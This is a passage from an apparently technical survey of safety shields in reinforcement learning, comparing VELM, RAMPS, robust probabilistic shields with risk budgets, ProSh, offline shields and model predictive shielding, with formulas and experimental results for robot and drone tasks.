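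The safety theorem has the same form as SPICE's, (1 − δ_M)^t, but it covers the whole task and doesn't assume that a safe action will be available, because the fallback always supplies one. It still assumes an accurate model, and the largest error seen so far may not be the largest possible, particularly in states the agent has not visited. The search for the laws is also not guaranteed to end.

Wang and Zhu compared VELM with SPICE on ten tasks, six of them from the SPICE paper, with five runs each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps overall, and almost all of its violations came from the first policy. They also measured how often each shield intervened:

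| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 11% | 70% |
| Obstacle on the route | 26% | 34% |
| Road, two dimensions | 3% | 18% |
| Car racing | 17% | 44% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12% | 81% |
| The same, with reward for moving the cart far | 16% | 55% |
| The same, with reward for swinging the pole | 1% | 78% |
| Molecular network with seven variables | 49% | 79% |

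SPICE was less safe despite intervening more, which suggests that its linear approximation led it to refuse safe actions and miss dangerous ones. The frequent interventions also reduced its reward, which was substantially lower than that of an unshielded SAC learner. VELM matched SAC on every task except the molecular network, where VELM's shield acted half the time. This comparison with an unshielded learner is missing from the SPICE paper, but it comes from the developers of a competing method.

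VELM's shield takes about 28% of the training time and the model about 9%. VELM computes the shield once for each policy, while SPICE solves an optimization problem at every step.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, do not use a separate program. They keep a neural network as the model and train the controller until a verifier can prove the controller itself safe for a fixed number of steps, and they gradually increase that number. This is closer to the verification methods in the previous section than to a shield.

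### RAMPS: one linear model for large systems

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (RAMPS; Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), which SPICE's first author co-wrote, instead keeps the quadratic program and tries to make it work on robots with hundreds of state variables.

RAMPS learns a single linear model for the whole state space instead of a new approximation at every step. For simple systems, ordinary linear regression may be enough. For others, a neural network first converts the state into a longer list of features, chosen to change almost linearly from one step to the next. Such a model is called a *Koopman* model.

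The safety condition is also stricter. Let m₀ be the current margin, meaning the distance to the limit, and let m_j be the predicted margin after j steps. RAMPS requires:

m_j ≥ λ^j · m₀ + E_j

E_j is the largest error that can accumulate over j steps. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the system may use up its margin. As λ approaches 0, the condition becomes the one in SPICE. The car with a speed limit of 1 has a current margin of 0.1. If λ is 0.5, the margin after one step must be at least 0.05 + 0.01, so the acceleration can be at most 0.4, compared with 0.9 under SPICE. The car approaches the limit gradually instead of reaching it in one step.

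At each step, RAMPS searches for the longest horizon, up to five steps, at which the program has a solution. If no horizon has one, a backup policy acts. This happened in under 2% of steps on the walking robots and never on the pendulum or the humanoid. The theorem that the system stays safe still assumes that a solution exists at every step, and Ambadkar and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier work can guarantee this in advance.

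Their tests used a pendulum and four simulated walking robots, the largest of which has 348 state variables. They also tested SPICE, both with its own linear model and with their Koopman model. The table gives the average number of violations during training. The first column shows the best result from three algorithms that treat safety as a constraint on average cost.

| Task | Constrained algorithms, best of three | SPICE, linear | SPICE, Koopman | RAMPS, Koopman with PPO | RAMPS, Koopman with SAC |
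|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 495 | 87 | 53 | 25 |
| Hopper | 620 | Failed | 459 | 172 | 49 |
| Cheetah | 122 | Failed | 169 | 26 | 21 |
| Ant | 1,221 | Failed | Failed | 111 | 242 |
| Humanoid | 172 | Failed | Failed | 154 | 11 |

"Failed" means that training stopped or that the agent never completed a safe episode. VELM also failed to train stably on the walking robots. RAMPS had the fewest violations on every task, but the size of its advantage depended on the learning algorithm. On the humanoid, RAMPS with PPO was hardly safer than the best constrained algorithm, and most of the improvement came with SAC.

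Without the error term, the shield let violations continue throughout training. However, a larger error bound reduces reward. On the cheetah, plain linear regression led to only 7 violations, but its larger errors made the shield more conservative, and the robot earned less reward than with the Koopman model.

RAMPS estimates ε from errors on data held back from training, typically choosing a value that 99% of them fall below. Its formal guarantee adds up the chance of a larger error at every step. That chance is at least 1% per step, so the theorem guarantees nothing after at most 100 steps. With 10,000 held-back samples, the paper's formula gives 4.7% per step, which lowers the limit to 21 steps. The low violation counts are therefore experimental evidence that the method works, and the theorem adds little for a robot that has to walk for longer than that.

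### Other sources for the model and the margin

A shield can also work from data without an explicit formula for the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes reachable sets directly from recorded data and adjusts the agent's plan until those sets no longer touch an obstacle. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* presents a shield for robots whose dynamics change unexpectedly. The shield uses recent observations to estimate the hidden quantities that affect the robot's motion, and sets its safety margins with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a range for the next error. The next section covers finite models, where the learner can instead estimate the probability of each transition.

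SPICE, VELM and RAMPS all leave the first policy unprotected. A designer who already has a cautious controller can avoid this. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl et al., 2026), the learner starts with such a controller and returns to it when its learned model predicts too much risk. The paper includes a proof of safety throughout learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also uses a backup policy, combined with a Gaussian process, a type of model that estimates its own uncertainty.

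## Shields for unknown transition probabilities

SPICE accepts a small probability of an accident because its learned model might be wrong. In some environments, even a perfect model would leave some risk. An agent that has to cross slippery tiles beside lava may slide in whatever it does, so a worst-case shield would find no safe action. A shield can still provide a weaker guarantee, that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays at or below a threshold p that the designer chooses.

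This promise depends on transition probabilities, which a worst-case model leaves out. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes them, giving the probability of every next state for each state and action. Designers rarely know these probabilities and have to estimate them, which they can do in a finite model by counting how often each transition occurs.

### Why a limit on each step doesn't limit the whole run

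Suppose a drone makes a series of deliveries. It can make each delivery by a shortcut, with a 2% chance of crashing, or by a detour with no risk. The designer accepts a 5% chance of a crash over the whole series.

A step-by-step shield like Tempest's applies this limit to each action separately. If the drone takes one shortcut and then only detours, the risk is 2%, so the shield permits the shortcut. At the next delivery it does the same calculation, gets 2% again and permits another. After ten shortcuts the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

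The shield needs to remember the risk already taken. It can do this with a *risk budget*, the probability of failure that it may still allow from now on. The budget starts at 5%. If the drone survives a shortcut, its new budget y′ has to satisfy:

0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · y′ ≤ 0.05

The crash counts as a budget of 1 because failure is then certain. The largest possible y′ is 3.06%, and after a second shortcut it is 1.08%. This is less than the 2% risk of a third shortcut, but the shield could permit that shortcut with probability 54%, since 54% of 2% is 1.08%. The risk over the whole series is then exactly 5%.

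### Robust Markov decision processes

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a risk budget with probabilities that the designer knows only roughly. Their model is a *robust MDP*, which replaces the single distribution over next states with a set of possible distributions, 𝒫(s, a). In the version they use for learning, each transition has a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

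𝒫(s, a) = all distributions μ with L(s, a, s′) ≤ μ(s′) ≤ U(s, a, s′) for every next state s′

The probabilities in each distribution must add up to 1. At every step, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy is safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p whatever the adversary picks. If every interval ran from 0 to 1, the adversary could choose any next state, and the robust MDP would be the worst-case model of the earlier sections.

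### How the shield uses the budget

Before learning starts, an algorithm computes a number β(s) for every state, which is an upper limit on the risk if the agent acts as safely as it can and the adversary does its worst. β is 1 in unsafe states. In all the others it satisfies:

β(s) ≥ min over a of max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′)

This is the probabilistic counterpart of an inductive invariant. The shield exists only if β is at most p in the starting state.

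At run time the agent proposes an action together with a budget v(s′) for each possible next state, which must be at least β(s′). If its current budget is y, the shield permits the proposal when:

max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

The agent may also propose a lottery between actions, like the 54% shortcut, in which case the left side of the test is an average over the lottery. If a proposal fails the test, the shield substitutes a fallback action or lottery computed in advance from β. When p is 0, the budget stays at 0 and the test becomes the switching rule from the first section, with the states where β is 0 as the invariant.

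Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is *sound*, meaning that every policy it permits is safe. The budget starts at p or less, never rises on average, and equals 1 in an unsafe state. Because it is also never negative, the probability that it reaches 1 is at most p. The argument works for any policy, so it covers training as well as deployment. However, p applies to each run separately. With a limit of 5%, 10,000 training runs could include about 500 accidents and still meet the guarantee.

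They also prove that the shield is *optimal*, meaning that it admits every policy that is safe for the robust MDP. To see why, take any safe policy and set each v(s′) to the policy's own worst-case risk from that point on. These budgets pass the test at every step. The result is exact if β is the lowest function that satisfies its inequality. If β is too high by up to e, the best return can fall by at most 2Bε, where B is the largest possible size of the return and:

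ε = e / (e + p − β(start))

With e = 0.001 and a gap of 0.04 between p and β(start), the loss is at most about 5% of B.

The shield is optimal only relative to the intervals, so it blocks a policy that is safe under the real probabilities if the policy is unsafe under any others that the intervals allow. Another theorem shows that the shield stops blocking such policies as the intervals shrink. If the shield tracks a simplified state, optimality also requires that the full history can be recovered from the simplified one, but soundness doesn't. The program used in the experiments is more restrictive than the shield in the theorem, because it divides any spare budget evenly among the next states instead of letting the agent divide it.

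### Intervals from samples

For each state and action, the program draws N samples from a simulator and counts how many lead to each next state. From each count, it computes a *Clopper-Pearson interval* for the transition probability. The upper end is the highest probability at which a count this low or lower would still be reasonably likely, and the lower end is the lowest probability at which a count this high or higher would be.

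For the drone's shortcut, the table shows how the 95% interval affects a shield with a 5% budget if exactly 2% of the simulated flights crash.

| Simulated flights | Crashes | 95% interval | Shortcuts the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | One, about 70% of the time |
| 500 | 10 | 1.0% to 3.6% | One, and a second about 40% of the time |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.6% to 2.4% | Two, and a third about 10% of the time |
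| Probability known | – | 2% | Two, and a third 54% of the time |

A shield that relied on the observed crash frequency would be less cautious, but it could be badly wrong. There is a 13% chance that 100 flights produce no crash, in which case the shield would estimate zero risk and permit shortcuts forever. The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is 3.6%.

A real model has many transitions, and the guarantee holds only if all their intervals are right. If there are ψ intervals and each is wrong with probability at most τ, they are all right with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 95% confidence over 5,000 transitions, τ has to be 0.00001, which makes each interval a little more than twice as wide as in the table when N is large.

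Samples also can't prove that a transition never happens. The designer therefore either supplies the graph of possible transitions or assumes that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. In the second case, sampling continues until the lower limits on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to so much that less than the minimum is left for any other transition.

### Six simulated tasks

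Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on variants of three environments.

| Task | What the agent must avoid | Permitted risk | States the shield tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast connection more than 50 times | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | A danger level above 20 | 50% | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | Stepping on a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Grid with bombs and medics | Getting no treatment soon after a bomb | 1% | 4,950 |
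| Pac-Man | Meeting the ghost | 5% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Meeting the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. At the top of that range, the plain bomb grid alone takes 22.5 million simulated steps. The experiments compared the proposed shield, with and without a known graph, to one that used the exact probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies directly.

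The robust shields met the required safety level in every task where they could be built. The frequency-based shield often had high returns but often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. With few samples, the robust shields had lower returns and were much safer than required. Their returns rose with sample size and came close to those of the shield with exact probabilities, but the paper gives returns only as curves, so the remaining gap is hard to quantify. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in one episode out of twenty has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure. The proof is therefore better evidence than the measurements that the robust shields meet the stricter safety limits.

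On slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples produced no shield because the intervals were so wide that β exceeded the permitted risk even in the starting state.

### When the agent proposes only an action

The optimality result depends on the agent submitting budgets for the next states, but most learning algorithms propose only an action or a probability distribution over actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in this case no shield can both keep every run within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged, even when the transition probabilities are known exactly.

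Suppose wind carries the drone to the east or west side of a building with equal probability. Each side has a safe route and a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash, and the limit on the overall crash probability is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side is safe, but a policy that takes it on both sides has a 10% risk. When the drone is in the east and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done in the west. Permitting both shortcuts lets the drone exceed the limit, and blocking either one interferes with a safe policy. A shield with declared budgets avoids this problem because the drone has to assign its risk budget before the wind blows, for example 10% to the east and nothing to the west.

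Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else, so it permits both shortcuts and can let the agent exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere and blocks both. A *saturated* shield permits only one choice, such as the eastern shortcut, and can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe.

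Their online method builds towards a saturated shield from the agent's own proposals. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it goes through the agent's choices and adds each one if the enlarged shield still meets the limit. The update has to wait until the episode ends because, if the shield could change during a flight, the drone would get permission for a riskier action whether it was blown east or west, and the risk would return to 10%.

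The table gives results for one of their tasks, a drone delivery on a 13×8 grid with a limit of 20%. The agent was trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, and its risk without a shield was 24.0%.

| Shield | Risk of the whole run | Choices left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step threshold | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built in advance from logged choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |
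| The same, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The step-by-step shield never intervened, so it gave no protection. Memory made a large difference here, but on a power-management task the memoryless shield was sometimes the most permissive of the safe shields. In some tests with less reckless agents, the step-by-step shield stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the online shield.

In most cases the logged shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. The online shield handled at least 700 checks per second in the speed tests, which is fast enough for many controllers. Heck and colleagues measured interference and risk but not reward, and they assume exact probabilities. They note that their shields would still give provable safety with a learned model if that model's accuracy were formally guaranteed.

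### Estimating the probabilities while learning

The agent in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has no simulator that can start from any chosen state. It knows which transitions are possible but has to learn their probabilities by acting. Its shield looks 100 steps ahead by default and blocks any action whose risk over those steps exceeds 5%. If no action passes, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

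Like the step-by-step shield in the drone example, this shield ignores past risk. Its default intervals have no confidence guarantee on finite data. A version with guaranteed intervals exists, but it needs more data, and in some cases its intervals never became precise enough to be useful. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental and comes from five small tasks, with 100 training runs for each setting.

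With the default settings, the final policies failed in 0% to 4.5% of episodes on four tasks and in 8.3% on the fifth, where one aircraft has to avoid another. The paper attributes the aircraft result to the order of exploration. The agent finds one tolerable route early and visits it often, so the route's intervals shrink and it looks safer than routes the agent has barely tried. The shield then keeps the agent on the first route even if a safer one exists.

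Two of the tasks show how much reward the agent gives up by using the shield. In the first, the agent has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well. In the second, it chooses between two roads and stays on the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state.

| Task | Shield | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity well | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
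| Gravity well | Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Gravity well | Learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Two roads | None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Two roads | Learned, looking 75 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Two roads | Learned, looking 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0% |

In the gravity well, the agent lost more than half of the return that a well-informed shield allows because it had to learn the transition probabilities. On the two roads, a lookahead that stopped before the end was useless.

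### ProSh: a budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model of the transition probabilities. It limits the expected total *cost* of a run, where the designer assigns a cost to each undesirable event. If the only cost is 1 for entering an unsafe state, which ends the run, the expected cost is the probability of entering an unsafe state, except that later events are discounted.

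The agent again carries a budget. A neural network called the *backup critic* estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action, and a second network, the backup policy, learns to choose the cheapest action. Suppose the proposed actions would need a budget of t on average, the agent has x left, and the critic puts the cost of the backup action at q. If t is more than x, the shield switches to the backup action with this probability (leaving out the discount):

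λ = (t − x) / (t − q)

For the drone's third shortcut, t is 2%, x is 1.08% and q is 0, so λ is 46% and the drone takes the shortcut 54% of the time, as before. A classical shield would block the shortcut, and so would a method that stops each run from exceeding its budget, because neither is based on the average, which is all that matters here.

The expected cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the extra term is 20, twice the cost limit of 10 in most of the experiments. Nobody can measure Δ directly in a continuous environment, because that would require knowing the true lowest cost for every state and action. The proof that the shield doesn't exclude good policies covers only deterministic environments.

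The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with three training runs each. ProSh stayed under the cost limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after the first few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two tasks with a goal and hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but individual runs could exceed it. The constrained algorithms CPO and FOCOPS earned somewhat more reward on the goal tasks but exceeded the limit. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a budget, was safe on all six tasks. It earned the most reward on one running task and almost none on the goal tasks. ProSh's results are better than its bound would suggest, which suggests that the critic's worst errors lay in states the robots rarely visited.

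### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner can't experiment and has only records of an earlier controller, the *baseline*. An existing method, SPIBB, copies the baseline where data are scarce and improves on it elsewhere, but it assumes the baseline is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) removes that assumption by shielding the baseline too.

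The shield is given the graph of possible transitions, the unsafe states and a set of target states, and it uses the records to build intervals for the transition probabilities. It permits an action if, even with the worst probabilities in the intervals, the agent can still achieve a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shielded baseline never takes a refused action and spreads that action's probability equally over the permitted ones. The learner copies the shielded baseline for every refused action and every action with too few records.

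The margin on each side of an estimated probability comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

η = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N)

N is the number of records for that state and action, and δ′ is the chance of error allowed for one transition. In a model with 1,000 transitions and 90% overall confidence, 100 records give a margin of 0.22 and 10,000 records give 0.022. The formula is simple but gives wide intervals for rare events. With 500 flights and 10 crashes, the upper limit on the shortcut's risk is 8.1% for a 95% Hoeffding interval and 3.6% for Clopper-Pearson. Galesloot and colleagues say that other methods may give tighter intervals.

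The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, each permitted action leaves a good enough chance of success. The method ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, so the theorem doesn't limit the risk of the whole run to θ.

They ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times for each setting, with and without the shield. The shielded learners did better on small datasets, and the gap closed on large ones. On the largest benchmark, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies learned from little data almost never fell in, but they also didn't reach the goal. The baselines mixed a sensible policy with random actions, which made up half of the mixture on three benchmarks and 95% on the fourth. A shield has more to correct in such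 a baseline than in a trusted controller.

### What protects the agent before the data arrive

When the transition graph is known, a robust shield gives some protection even without samples. The probability intervals are then so wide that it permits only actions that can be proved safe from the graph alone, as a worst-case finite shield would. This is enough when a risk-free course of action exists. When every route carries some risk, the graph alone doesn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 50% one, so the agent needs other protection until there are enough samples to estimate the risks.

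| Method | Guarantee | Source of the probabilities | Protection while they are poorly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval shield with declared budgets | Risk of each run at most p, with 95% confidence in the tests | Simulator samples of every state and action | Accidents happen only in the simulator, and no shield exists until the samples suffice |
| Online saturated shield | Risk of each run at most the limit | Assumed exact | None, but it starts with only the safest actions |
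| Adaptive shield | None for a whole run | The agent's own experience | The least risky-looking actions |
| ProSh | Expected cost within the budget plus an error term | None, a learned critic estimates cost | The critic's current estimate and an optional safety margin |
| Offline shield | Each permitted action leaves a good chance of success, with 90% confidence | Records of a baseline | The agent doesn't act, and the learner copies the shielded baseline |

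The adaptive shield and ProSh learn in the environment they are supposed to keep safe, so their protection matters most early on, when it is weak. For its first 1,000 episodes the adaptive shield has no data, hardly any action passes its test, and it mostly permits whichever action looks least risky. ProSh starts with an untrained critic, whose errors can be large. The designer can hold back part of the agent's budget at first, and the ProSh paper suggests future work on adjusting the amount held back to the critic's accuracy.

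Stricter protection at this stage would also slow the learning needed to move past it. The adaptive shield blocks both actions known to be dangerous and actions the agent has hardly tried, because it can't distinguish between them. Its designers therefore let the agent take a random action without consulting the shield at 5% of steps. When they limited these random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks, including the gravity well.

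## Backup controllers checked by simulating ahead

Most of the shields described so far rely on an advance calculation that covers every state the system might visit, such as an invariant or a table of risks. *Model predictive shielding* (MPS), which Osbert Bastani presented at a control conference in 2021, does its calculation while the system runs, and only for the state the system is about to enter. The designer supplies a fallback and a small *base set* of states in which the fallback provably stays safe forever. For a car, the fallback can be full braking and the base set can be all the states in which the car is stopped at a safe spot. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by the fallback, and allows the action if the simulated car stops without hitting anything.

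### The check before each action

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *recoverable* if the fallback, starting there, reaches the base set within N steps without entering an unsafe state. At each step, MPS does the following:

1. The network proposes an action in the current state.
2. The shield uses a model to predict the next state.
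3. The shield simulates the fallback from that predicted state for up to N steps.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts for one step, and the procedure starts again.

The safety argument is the induction from the first section, with the recoverable states as the invariant. If the shield accepts the network's action, it has checked that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the action, the fallback takes the first step of a safe path to the base set, so the next state is recoverable too. The shield tests one state at a time for membership in the invariant and never computes the whole set.

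The fallback needs a proof only inside the base set. Outside it, a bad fallback reduces the number of recoverable states but can't cause an accident, because its mistakes show up in simulation before the real system makes them.

A short horizon can make SPICE unsafe, but it only makes MPS more conservative. With a five-step horizon, SPICE let a car 45 m from a wall at 20 m/s coast until it could no longer stop in time. MPS requires the simulated car to stop within the horizon. With a long horizon, it blocks coasting because full braking afterwards would end in the wall. With N = 5, it also blocks coasting, because 2.5 seconds of braking at 5 m/s² can't stop a car moving at 20 m/s. With N = 5, the car could never go faster than 12.5 m/s, even on an empty road.

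Each check takes at most N + 1 steps of simulation, one for the proposed action and N for the fallback. The check must be repeated at every decision, but the computation it requires doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for methods that divide the whole state space into cells.

The guarantee holds in the worst case, during both training and deployment, but it requires a model that predicts the single next state exactly. If an action could lead to several next states, the simulation would have to follow all of them.

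### When the fallback can only brake

A fallback that brings a car to a halt doesn't take the car's destination into account. Suppose the wall in the first section's example is a parked lorry, which the car can pass by moving 2 m to the side. The car is 10 m from the lorry, travelling at 7 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². The network has learned that the car's destination is straight ahead, so every half second it proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².

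| Time | Speed | Distance to lorry | Proposal to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7 m/s | 10 m | Refused |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 m/s | 7.1 m | Allowed |
| 1 s | 5.5 m/s | 4.6 m | Refused |
| 1.5 s | 3 m/s | 2.5 m | Refused |
| 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m | Allowed |
| 2.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.1 m | Refused |
| 3 s | 0 | 0.9 m | Allowed |
| 3.5 s | 1 m/s | 0.65 m | Refused |
| 4 s | 0 | 0.55 m | Allowed |
| 4.5 s | 1 m/s | 0.3 m | Refused |
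| 5 s | 0 | 0.2 m | Refused from now on |

The car repeatedly stops and starts until it is 20 cm behind the lorry, then stays there. It never reaches its destination, even though every decision was safe.

The car would have done better to steer around the lorry. After the first half second of braking, it is 7.1 m from the lorry and moving at 4.5 m/s. If it can accelerate sideways as hard as it can brake, moving 2 m to the side takes about 1.3 seconds and 5.7 m of road. It could still stop in time at every decision until it is clear of the lorry.

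Banerjee and colleagues measure this kind of loss with *recovery regret*:

RR = E[I(s) · (V*(s) − Q*(s, g(s)))]

I(s) is 1 if the shield intervenes in state s and 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the highest total reward that any policy could collect from s. Q*(s, g(s)) is the total reward if the fallback g acts once and the best possible policy acts afterwards. The average E is over the states that the shielded system visits. Recovery regret is high when the shield intervenes often, or when each intervention loses a lot of reward.

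Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the experiments, the number of interventions under MPS often rose as training went on. The network explored less and kept more strictly to the direct route, where obstacles repeatedly blocked it.

### Planning a way out

*Dynamic model predictive shielding* (DMPS) keeps the recoverability check and changes what happens after a refusal. Instead of handing control straight to the fallback, a planner searches for the sequence of actions a₀ to aₙ that maximises:

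R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

R is the reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every state from s₀ to sₙ must be recoverable. The system executes only the first action of the plan, then repeats the procedure at the next step. If the planner finds no plan, the ordinary fallback acts.

The safety argument needs one more case, for actions chosen by the planner. These actions lead to recoverable states because the planner considers only actions that do. Even a poor search therefore doesn't put the agent at risk. Behind the lorry, the planner could choose to brake once and then pass, since the car can still stop throughout that manoeuvre.

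The last term, Q, comes from a second network, the *Q-function*, which the learning algorithm trains along with the first to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. This lets a short plan account for events beyond its end. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, where one side leads to a puddle that reduces its reward. The puddle lies beyond the end of the plan, but the trained Q-function assigns that side a lower value.

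The planner also helps the network, which learns from the planner's actions, so its training data contains examples of getting around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. Early in training, the Q-function is poor, and so are the plans.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the promising branches. Banerjee and colleagues ran it with a depth of 5 steps, 100 expansions and 10 sampled actions per expansion, so it examined about 1,000 states and checked each for recoverability. This took 0.4 seconds per intervention in single-threaded Python. A faster language would speed this up, but the search space grows exponentially with depth, which their measurements of the number of expansions needed roughly confirmed.

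### What a longer plan buys

Banerjee and colleagues prove a limit on the regret of the planner's first action a in any state s:

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + ε

B is the Q-function's largest error in the states the agent could reach in n steps, and ε is the planner's own shortfall, which shrinks to zero as it examines more samples. The factor of 2 arises because the Q-function might overrate the plan the planner chose and underrate the best one. Both errors are discounted by γⁿ. If the rewards and state space are bounded and the Q-function is continuous, recovery regret is therefore at most proportional to γⁿ, given unlimited samples.

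The limit decays exponentially with planning depth, but the decay is slow at practical depths. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, γ⁵ is about 0.95, so five steps of planning reduce the limit by about 5%. Halving it would take 69 steps. At practical depths, a better Q-function therefore lowers the limit much more than a longer plan.

The proof also leaves out the rule that every planned state must be recoverable. It compares the planner's choice with the best sequence of actions, assuming the planner can always choose it. But if the quickest route goes through a closing gap at a speed from which the robot could not stop, the planner has to reject that route however far ahead it plans. The theorem holds where the best route stays recoverable. Elsewhere, some regret remains that only a more capable fallback can remove.

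### Thirteen navigation and control tasks

The experiments used five static tasks, four of them taken from REVEL's experiments or closely related to tasks there, and eight tasks with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, a circular wall with one opening rotates around the goal. The hardest version has two thick walls, so the robot has only a short time to get through each opening. Each moving-obstacle task had two versions, one with a robot that can accelerate in any direction and one with a robot steered by two driven wheels.

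The table gives averages over five training runs for the moving-obstacle tasks. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps.

| Robot | Task | Interventions per episode, MPS | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Any direction | One gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Any direction | Two gates | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
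| Any direction | Two thick gates | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two wheels | Moving obstacles | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two wheels | One gate | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two wheels | Two gates | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two wheels | Two thick gates | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The planner helped most where the robot got stuck under MPS. At the two thick gates, the any-direction robot under MPS approached the first opening, and the fallback pushed it back out. By the end of training, most of these runs still couldn't pass the first gate. With one gate, MPS hardly needed to intervene, and the planner made almost no difference.

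Averaged over the eight tasks, DMPS needed 21.3 interventions per episode and MPS needed 90.4. This matches the 76% reduction that Banerjee and colleagues claim, though their text gives different averages, 24.7 and 124.1. They also claim 29% higher returns. In their published returns, averaged over all 13 tasks, MPS is 29% below DMPS, so DMPS is about 41% above MPS. The tasks have different reward scales, so neither percentage means much.

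DMPS had its weakest result on the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles. It still intervened 105 times per episode, which adds 42 seconds of planning at 0.4 seconds per intervention. The spread between runs was about 40 interventions for each method, as large as the gap between the two methods.

Three algorithms without a shield (CPO, a PPO variant with an adjustable safety penalty, and TD3 with a fixed one) earned negative returns on all eight tasks. Because of their harsh penalties, they learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal. On the static tasks, these algorithms often matched the shielded methods. DMPS and MPS no longer needed to intervene on those tasks by the end of training, and MPS earned a higher return than DMPS on mountain-car (85.1 against 81.2).

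Banerjee and colleagues also ran REVEL, but only on the static tasks, because a worst-case model for the moving obstacles would have been hard to write. REVEL earned less than DMPS on all five. They write that MPS consistently outperformed REVEL, but REVEL earned more on the task with an obstacle on the route, 9.3 to −1.8. They replaced the reward functions from the REVEL paper with more standard ones, so these returns are not comparable with REVEL's original results.

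They repeated the hardest any-direction gate task with planning depths of 1, 5 and 9. Performance was much worse with a depth of 1. Learning was faster with a depth of 9 than with 5 but reached the same final performance, so five steps were enough on this task.

### Planning before the last safe moment

DMPS starts planning only when the next action would take the agent out of the recoverable states. By then the agent may have few good options left. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that intervening at the last moment can also make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Their shield therefore starts planning as soon as the network's policy would become unsafe within the next N steps.

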